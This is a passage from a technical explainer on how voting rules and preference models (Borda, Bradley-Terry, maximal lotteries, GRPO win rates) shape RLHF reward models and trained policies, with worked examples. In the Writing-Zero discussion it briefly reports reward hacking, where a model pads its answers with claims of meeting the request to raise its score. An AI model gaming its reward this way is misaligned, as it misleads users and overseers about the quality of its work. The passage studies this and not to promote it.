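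This bound on distortion is 1.3 at η = 2, about 2.5 at η = 5 and 5.0 at η = 10. It grows as raters become more consistent, because mistakes help indicate how strong a rater's preference is. A rater who sometimes picks the worse response probably doesn't care much, but one who never does could have a strong preference or a slight one.

No method can guarantee less than K for long lists when each rater makes one comparison. For example, at η = 5, suppose 2.5% of raters value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other raters value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Every comparison is then almost exactly 50–50, and a small adjustment to these numbers makes it exact. The special response has about 2.5 times the average utility of the others, but no method can identify it because the data are equivalent to fair coin tosses.

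The proof for Borda has to use the inequality twice, because a Borda winner may not beat the best response directly. It compares both with the average rival, which gives an upper bound of K², or about 6.4 at η = 5. This bound may overstate the real risk. Gölz and colleagues show that Borda's worst case is strictly above K with three or more responses, and at least about η when η is large, but its exact value is unknown. The gap between 2.5 and 6.4 is therefore partly due to what they can prove about each rule. Both numbers are also for the worst possible population, so they can't be used to tell which rule does better on a typical one.

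### When training limits how far the model can move

These bounds assume that the trained model can return any response. In practice, developers limit how far training can move it from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues show that the loss from RLHF can then grow exponentially with η. The following version of their example uses η = 5.

| Response | Value to 97.5% of raters | Value to 2.5% of raters | Average utility | Win rate against L |
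|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.2 | 0 | 0.195 | 3.0% |
| K | 0 | 1 | 0.025 | 3.1% |
| L | 1 | 0 | 0.975 | – |

Suppose nearly every comparison includes L. K does slightly better than J against L, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives K a higher reward, even though 71% of raters prefer J to K. This matters only if training can't choose L. Suppose the starting model writes J and K equally often and almost never writes L. With a moderate limit on how far the model can move from its starting point, training can shift probability between J and K but can't make L common. RLHF then moves almost all the probability to K, whose average utility is about an eighth of J's. At η = 10, a similar population gives a factor of about 500 rather than 8.

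Maximal lotteries keep their guarantee of K under the same limit, relative to the best policy the limit allows. The corresponding training method, Nash learning from human feedback, searches for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average. It would favour J in this example because it uses the direct comparisons between J and K.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the compared responses and the starting model's own responses. They study a version of RLHF that caps the size of rewards. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly as η times the mismatch, measured as the logarithm of the largest factor by which a response's probability differs between the two sources. Without a mismatch, distortion is at most proportional to η, as it is for maximal lotteries. A developer who compares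 responses from the model about to be trained therefore has a much lower risk of high distortion than one who reuses a dataset from other models.

The guarantee for Borda also requires that the two responses in each pair be drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any value of η if the developer correlates the draws, for example by matching certain responses mostly with each other. Maximal lotteries keep the same bound as long as every pair has some chance of being compared, because they treat each pair separately. Gölz and colleagues see correlated pairing as a concern for Chatbot Arena, which fits a Bradley-Terry model and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

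All of Gölz and colleagues' results hold with one comparison per rater if there are very many raters, because these methods use only pooled counts. More comparisons per rater don't improve the guarantees for Borda or maximal lotteries, but a method that links each person's answers might then beat K. With two or more comparisons per rater, their proof that K can't be beaten covers only methods that rarely choose a response that loses every contest, which include both Borda and maximal lotteries.

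The table below compares the four rules, assuming evenly drawn pairs and unlimited raters.

| | Borda | Bradley-Terry | Copeland | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual contests | Only the average | Only the average | Only the number won | Used, but absent from the result |
| Cycles | Cancel out | Cancel out | Can produce ties | Produce a mix |
| Size of majorities | Used | Used | Ignored | Used only without a Condorcet winner |
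| Strength of preference | Only through raters' inconsistency | Only through raters' inconsistency | Ignored | Only through raters' inconsistency |
| Who said what | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Running example | B first | B first | A first | A every time |
| 23-voter cycle | C first | C first | Three-way tie | A 27%, B 64%, C 9% |

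## Turning scores into a reward model and a trained policy

A ranking of a fixed list only covers responses that raters have already compared, but reinforcement learning needs scores for the new responses the language model writes at every step. Even the responses in the dataset have few comparisons each. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts Chatbot Arena, where 130 models had taken part in about 1.7 million comparisons, with preference training, where N responses typically come with only N/2 comparisons. Each response then appears in one comparison, so its win fraction is 0 or 1, as in HH.

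The developer therefore needs a network that can apply what it learns from one prompt to another. If concise answers win across thousands of prompts, the network can give a high score to a concise answer to a new prompt. Springall solved a simpler version of this problem in 1973 by replacing each competitor's free reward in a Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of its known features. In a language model, the features come from an embedding of the prompt and response.

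### Three ways to learn from sparse comparisons

Developers usually train the network on pairs of responses with the Bradley-Terry loss. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they typically start from a language model and add a small layer that converts its final internal state into one number. The same network scores both responses in a comparison, and training adjusts its weights to raise the winner's score relative to the loser's. Anything that adds the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt cancels out, so the network doesn't need to learn whether a prompt is easy or hard. After training, it can score a single response.

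Sun and colleagues prove that the network's reward gaps approach the true ones over most of the embedding space as comparisons accumulate. The proof assumes that a Bradley-Terry model describes the raters and that the reward is a smooth enough function of the embedding. Their bound is weaker for very one-sided pairs, because a small error in a probability near 0 or 1 produces a large error in the reward gap.

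A simpler method is to split each pair into two training examples. The developer labels the winning response 1 and the losing response 0, then trains an ordinary classifier to predict each label from the prompt and that response alone. The classifier's predicted log-odds of winning serve as the reward. If a response has several comparisons, the developer can use regression to predict its win fraction instead.

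The classifier is a Borda method because the prediction that minimises its loss for any response is that response's chance of beating the rivals it was paired with. This is the response's Borda score if those rivals were drawn at random. Converting the predictions to log-odds preserves their order. Like Borda, the classifier is sensitive to unequal opponents. It must also learn how strong the competition is likely to be for each prompt, which the Bradley-Terry loss cancels out. For example, a good answer to a prompt where every answer is good wins only half the time.

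In the last method, the developer trains a pairwise model that reads a prompt and two responses and predicts which one a rater would choose. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes a group of K responses to each prompt, the pairwise model compares every pair, and each response's reward is its win rate within the group. This win rate estimates the response's Borda score against the language model's current output. The pairwise model can represent cycles, which a single score cannot, but it needs more calls. For eight responses, it needs 28 calls, while an ordinary reward model needs eight. *IRPM* (2026) uses pairwise data to train a model that scores each response on its own, mainly to avoid these extra calls.

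### Classification against Bradley-Terry

Sun and colleagues compared the first two methods in more than 12,000 training runs. They used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts and six versions of the Gemma and Llama 3 language models. They used an existing "golden" reward model in place of raters. To test a trained reward model, they generated 500 responses to each prompt, picked the one with the highest predicted reward and checked its golden reward.

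The classifiers generally did better. The researchers then varied the share of wrong labels from about 5% to 38% while holding the number of comparisons at 40,000. Bradley-Terry was better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, and the classifiers were better above that. With fairly noisy labels, the classifiers also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

The simulated labels followed a Bradley-Terry model exactly, since the chance of a correct label was a logistic function of the golden reward gap. A mismatch between the model and the raters therefore can't explain why the classifiers did better. They probably did better because they were easier to fit to noisy data.

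In this simulation, every wrong label was a random error relative to one true reward, and there were no groups of raters with different tastes. The results therefore don't show that classification is better whenever raters disagree more than 10% of the time, as they do on many real datasets. Picking the best of 500 responses also depends only on the order of the scores, so the experiment did not test their spacing.

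Sun and colleagues also tried comparing responses to different prompts. Two answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, so the label is nearly random. If rewards within a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and raters follow a Bradley-Terry model, only about 67% of labels favour the better answer. Responses to different prompts usually differ more in quality. Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs did better, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar. A reward model can easily score answers to two unrelated questions, but a person may not know what it means to compare them. Cross-prompt labels also lead to a different Borda score, which gives an advantage to answers to pleasant or easy prompts.

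### Rivals that change during training

Training on win-rate rewards usually uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, often divides by the group's standard deviation, and then makes responses with positive results more likely. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group.

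Each comparison produces one win, so the average win rate in a group is always one half, however much the language model improves. A developer therefore cannot use the average reward to track progress. The expected update raises or lowers each response's probability according to how far its Borda score against the current model's output is above or below one half. In effect, the language model plays a zero-sum game against itself, and Gao and colleagues show that training can settle only at an equilibrium of that game. When the game is scored by win rates, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery.

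A win-rate reward can therefore start out favouring the Borda winner and end up favouring the Condorcet winner. In the running example, suppose the starting model produces A, B and C equally often. Counting a response against itself as half a win, the initial win rates are 0.66 for B, 0.51 for A and 0.33 for C, so training favours B. But B leads only because of its wins over C, and C becomes rarer as training continues. Once C makes up less than 2% of the output, A has a higher win rate than B, because A beats B 51% of the time. With enough further training and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the model ends up producing almost only A.

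In practice, training might well stop before an advantage of one percentage point had any visible effect. To keep the Borda ranking throughout training, a developer can compare new responses with a fixed set, such as responses from the starting model. If majority preferences form a cycle, the update does not maximize any fixed objective, and the policy may circle the maximal lottery without reaching it.

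Subtracting the group average doesn't harm pure win rates, because the average is constant. But it matters if the developer adds a bonus for responses that differ from the rest of the group, perhaps to stop the model from giving only the most popular answer. Gao and colleagues prove that GRPO keeps none of a pairwise diversity bonus with two responses per group, a third of it with four, and three sevenths with eight.

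They found the same kind of failure when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model to match the spread of answers in international opinion surveys. Training with GRPO on two responses per question made the model give the majority's answer nearly every time and raised its squared error from 0.20 to 0.49. Their corrected version of GRPO, which credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward, reduced the error to 0.08.

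### Experiments with win-rate rewards

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct comparison with a Bradley-Terry reward model. They used their company's preference data for creative writing to train a pairwise model that critiques two texts before scoring both. During reinforcement learning, they randomly chose one response in each group as the reference. Every other response got a reward of +1 for beating it and −1 otherwise, so each reward is a Borda estimate from a single comparison. Because these responses were all compared with the same reference, none gained an advantage from a weaker opponent.

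They compared this with training the same 32-billion-parameter language model on an ordinary scalar reward model, the kind usually fit with the Bradley-Terry loss. Judged by a separate evaluation model, the pairwise version improved more steadily and was less prone to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving its answers. A common example was adding a long explanation of how well the text met the user's request. But the pairwise model also reasoned in writing before it judged, and the two versions used different reinforcement-learning algorithms, so either difference could explain the improvement.

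*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports. An AI judge either scored each report separately or compared all eight reports in a group. The paper used the same judge for all its rewards, which makes the comparison between methods cleaner, but none of the methods used a Bradley-Terry model.

| Reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
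|---|---|---|
| Best method with separate scores | 42.8 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Knockout tournaments, ten designs | 41.2–52.3 | 46.0–55.1 |

The win rate led after one pass and tied after two. The best tournament designs did better still, but their results varied erratically. In one design, the score after the first pass was 50.0 with two repeats of the tournament, 42.6 with three and 49.9 with four. More repeats should make the results more reliable, so the drop at three suggests that differences of several points may be due to chance. The judge that supplied the rewards also scored the final reports, which could favour any method that learned its preferences.

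*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that an image model trained on win rates scored 69.5 on the paper's own test of how well pictures match their descriptions, compared with 63.6 for the best model trained on separate scores and 61.3 before training. An AI model marked this test as well. The win-rate version avoided the dark or oversaturated pictures that the other rewards encouraged, but it used a newer judge that reasons before choosing, so again the type of reward was not the only difference.

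Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to how GRPO scales rewards. Separate scores for similar images are often nearly equal, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences into large updates. *ArenaRL* (2026) describes a similar problem with bunched scores when training agents for open-ended tasks such as travel planning. Win rates spread the scores out, but they can still exaggerate trivial differences. If a judge consistently ranks eight responses, their win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, however similar the responses are. Using the pairwise model's predicted probabilities would keep the rewards for similar responses close together, provided that the developer doesn't also divide by the standard deviation.

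AI judges supplied the rewards in all these experiments, and none of the experiments isolates the effect of choosing between win rates and Bradley-Terry. A clean test would train both kinds of model on the same human choices, use the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, and have people judge the results.

### When every rater prefers the response that scores lower

Sharing weights between responses can also make a reward model contradict a unanimous preference. If every rater prefers one response to another, Borda ranks the preferred response higher, and so does a Bradley-Terry fit with a separate reward for each response. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a linear reward model, which applies one set of feature weights to all responses, can rank it lower.

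The example below puts numbers into their construction. Three answers differ in length and clarity, and each has a slightly trimmed version. Trimming also makes the short answer a little clearer. Sixty percent of raters value length at 1 per unit and clarity at 3 per unit. The other 40% value length at −1 per unit and don't care about clarity.

| Answer | Length | Clarity | Value to 60% | Value to 40% | Borda score | Linear reward |
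|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Long, trimmed | 1.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Medium, trimmed | 0.9 | 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Short, trimmed and clearer | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.52 | −0.02 |

Every rater prefers the trimmed short answer to the original short one, the majority because it is clearer and the minority because it is shorter. But a linear Bradley-Terry model fit to all 15 pairs gives the trimmed answer a lower reward than the original.

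The reward model has only two weights to fit all the comparisons. In 12 of the 15 pairs, the answers differ a lot in length, and 60% of raters choose the longer one in each of these pairs. A weight of 0.22 on length explains most of this preference. Clarity gets a weight of only 0.09 because the clearer answers are also longer, and length already explains most of their wins. With these weights, the trimmed short answer's score falls more from its lost length than it rises from its added clarity. Correcting the mistake would hardly reduce the total loss, because the two short answers have nearly the same features, and it would worsen the fit to the other pairs.

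The example already uses the whole population's preferences, so adding raters would not help, but asking different questions might. In the linear model of Ge and colleagues' 2026 paper, described earlier, raters compare responses that differ in every direction equally often. If the example's comparisons were chosen this way, clarity would get most of the weight.

The 2024 theorem covers a wide class of loss functions, including the Bradley-Terry loss. It also shows that these methods can fail to produce a ranking that agrees with every majority, even when some set of weights would produce it. Replacing individual choices with majority labels fixes this failure but not the one on unanimous preferences. According to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that the failure on unanimous preferences also occurs in more flexible kinds of reward model.

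Ge and colleagues (2024) propose an alternative called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the responses that could come first in such a ranking, it picks the one with the highest Copeland score. It then fills second place in the same way, keeping the first choice fixed, and continues down the list. A linear program can check at each step whether suitable weights exist. In the example, the method returns the majority's ranking, with the trimmed short answer above the original.

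The rule would be hard to use on ordinary preference data. When a pair has only one label, every preference in the data looks unanimous, and there may be no set of weights that respects them all. Like Copeland's rule, it also doesn't take the size of majorities into account. It is mainly useful for showing that a linear reward model can respect unanimous preferences if the developer doesn't choose its weights by minimising an average loss.

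### Two sources of error in a reward model

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, define a reward model's error as its average loss minus the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve if it knew every preference probability. This error is exactly the sum of an embedding loss, which comes from responses that the network cannot tell apart, and an agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no single score per response can reproduce.

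In the running example, with three distinguishable answers, all of the error is agreement cost. The Bradley-Terry fit has an average loss of 0.575. A predictor that used the true probabilities would still have a loss of 0.462, because it has no information about which rater will choose next. The agreement cost is the difference, 0.113 per comparison.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff with three responses in a cycle, each beating the next two thirds of the time. If the network can tell all three apart, its best fit gives them equal rewards and predicts 50% for every pair, for an agreement loss of 0.057 per comparison. If its embedding can't distinguish two of them, their preferences against the third average out to 50%, which a single score fits perfectly. The agreement loss is then zero, but the embedding loss is 0.057. A richer embedding here moves the error from the embedding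 loss to the agreement loss without changing the total.

The paper proves that, as an embedding becomes more detailed, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls and a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. It concludes that the most detailed embedding may not be best. In tests on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers, an embedding of intermediate size often gave the lowest total error.

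With unlimited data and a flexible enough scoring layer, extra detail cannot raise the lowest achievable error, because a network that can tell more responses apart can still give them the same reward. The results for intermediate sizes probably reflect limited data or limits on the scoring layer. For a developer, the agreement cost is more useful as a warning that a better network will not fix every error. Dong and colleagues also show that training the embedding and the reward together is not guaranteed to reduce either part.

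### The same ranking can train different policies

Suppose a developer has avoided these problems and has two reward models that rank every response identically, one giving Bradley-Terry rewards and the other giving Borda scores. With the usual penalty for leaving the starting model, the policy that maximises average reward minus the penalty is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ)

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing y, r(y) is the score and λ is the strength of the penalty. The formula multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Halpern and colleagues note that this factor follows the Borda order. The final probabilities may not follow it, because a response that the starting model wrote very often can remain more probable than one with a higher score. Gölz and colleagues prove that a fixed limit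 on how far the policy moves from the starting model is equivalent to a penalty of suitable strength.

If three responses have Bradley-Terry rewards of 6, 1 and 0, and the model describes the raters exactly, their Borda scores are about 0.995, 0.369 and 0.136. The gap between the top two responses is five times the gap between the bottom two on the reward scale, but only 2.7 times on the Borda scale, because the logistic function flattens out when a response wins nearly every time.

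Comparing Bradley-Terry rewards and Borda scores at the same penalty λ would be unfair because the Borda scores cover a much smaller range. If the starting model produces all three responses equally often, the best response gets a probability of 88% with either λ = 2 on Bradley-Terry rewards or λ = 0.264 on Borda scores. The table shows the effect of these two penalties on a second prompt, where the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0 and raters are more divided.

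| Prompt | Response | Bradley-Terry, λ = 2 | Borda, λ = 0.264 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters mostly agree | Best | 88% | 88% |
| | Middle | 7% | 8% |
| | Worst | 4% | 3% |
| Raters are divided | Best | 42% | 56% |
| | Middle | 33% | 29% |
| | Worst | 25% | 15% |

On the first prompt, tuning the penalty removes nearly all the difference. But a developer normally uses one penalty for all prompts, and on the second prompt the Borda version concentrates more on the best response. So Borda scores train the policy more strongly than Bradley-Terry where raters are divided, and less strongly where they agree.

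Borda scores also limit how far training can go, because they cannot differ by more than 1. With a penalty of 0.264, training can multiply the odds of one response over another by at most 44. Bradley-Terry rewards have no such limit, so a strange response mistakenly given a reward of 30 can dominate the output. The drawback of the limit is that Borda scores hardly separate responses that nearly always win, even if the difference between them is a rare but serious error.

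Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO often does, makes the two scales more alike. For a group of the first three responses, Bradley-Terry rewards become 1.40, −0.51 and −0.89, and Borda scores become 1.36, −0.36 and −1.00. With two responses per group, the scales are equivalent, because the better response always gets +1 and the other −1. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that GRPO with groups of two therefore optimises a pairwise preference, as Nash learning does.

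The two scales can even rank two policies in opposite orders. A language model cannot always choose each response separately, and a bold style might produce excellent answers to some requests and poor ones to others. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 6 on 30% of requests and 0 on the rest, while another always earns 1. The first has the higher average reward, at 1.8, but raters prefer the second policy's response 51% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) shows that maximising reward can conflict with maximising the chance of winning in this way, even if raters follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly. It proposes training on the predicted log-odds of winning. Under Bradley-Terry, these are differences in reward, so the two goals coincide.

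### What the penalty does to each voting rule

The penalty also affects which voting rule the trained policy follows. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* (ICML 2026) studies this effect for both standard RLHF and Nash learning. It proves that the penalty improves the properties of the von Neumann winner, another name for a maximal lottery, by the standard requirements of voting theory. Borda still fails key requirements with the penalty included. The paper concludes that developers have a principled reason to prefer Nash-type methods.

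In the running example, the penalty affects the two rules differently. Suppose again that the starting model writes A, B and C equally often. Under standard RLHF, B ends up more likely than A for every value of λ, because the formula multiplies B's probability by a larger factor. The penalty affects only how much more likely B is.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) subtracts a penalty from each policy's chance of winning, based on how far the policy has moved from the starting model. At the equilibrium, the formula above still holds, but r(y) is the response's win rate against the trained policy. With a penalty above about 0.08, C remains common enough for B to have a higher win rate than A, so the policy favours B, as Borda does. Below that, C nearly disappears and the policy favours A.

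The penalty also removes the sudden jump that made maximal lotteries look arbitrary. With λ = 0.01, the policy writes A about 73% of the time and B about 27%. If two raters in every hundred changed their minds about A and B, the two shares would swap. A developer who sets the penalty in Nash learning is therefore also choosing between the Borda winner and the majority's favourite, even if they only want to keep training stable.
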